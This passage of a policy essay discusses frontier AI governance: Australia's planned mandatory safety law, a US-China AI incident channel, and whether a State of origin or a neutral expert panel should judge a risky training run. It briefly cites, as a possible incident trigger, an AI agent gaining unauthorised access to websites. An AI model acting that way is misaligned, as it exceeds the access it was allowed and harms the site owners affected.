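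On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, describes the plan. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, but the announcement included no draft, starting date or definition of a frontier company.

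Australia aimed these measures at the companies and at gaps in its own law. Their advantage over Article 11 is that Australia can require information as a condition of access to its market without waiting for American consent. The evaluations could supply evidence for a later request, and Australia's own rules would strengthen its position in consultations.

This approach gives a small country less leverage than the EU, since a developer could leave its market, and a developer that never operated there would not be subject to its rules. Companies may also report less if their reports can be used to punish them. The Rapid Review recommended exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents, but the November announcement of the new law did not mention any.

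### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China agreed at their September summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry also announced the channel and a November round. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

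Before the November round, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted experts with different ideas about when the two states should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents.

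As announced, the channel resembles Article 17 more than Article 11, because it concerns incidents that have already begun. Neither government committed to telling the other about a planned run. A record of incidents could still give each state better grounds for asking about the other's next run.

### Who should decide?

Article 11 leaves the State of origin to judge a question in which it has an interest. A government may want the tax revenue, military advantage or prestige of a leading AI company. InfoCom notes that Trump has described beating China as the priority in AI, so a foreign state could reasonably doubt that his officials would give its objections much weight. A State of origin can also weaken the other state's case by withholding evidence that state needs for its documented explanation.

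Others would answer that only the State of origin can make an informed decision, because it can inspect the data centre, demand confidential test results and take the developer to court. A foreign government has less information and may have its own reasons to object. If China and the United States could suspend each other's runs on request, each could use the procedure to hold back its competitor. This is the danger the Commission saw in a veto, and it is greater for a technology in which the two countries are racing.

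The second view is right about who should make the first decision, but its claim about information is weaker than it seems. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, so on some questions its staff may know more than American officials who have not tested them. Australia learned of the June breach from OpenAI, not from the American government.

Better information would not remove the conflict of interest, so a neutral check would still be useful. States could set up a standing panel of experts before any dispute arises, which would avoid the nine months that Article 19 allows for this. The panel could examine test results and logs under a duty of confidentiality and report only whether the finding of no risk was reasonable. The State of origin would keep its secrets and its power to decide, but it would have to publicly explain any decision to go ahead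 against the panel's advice.
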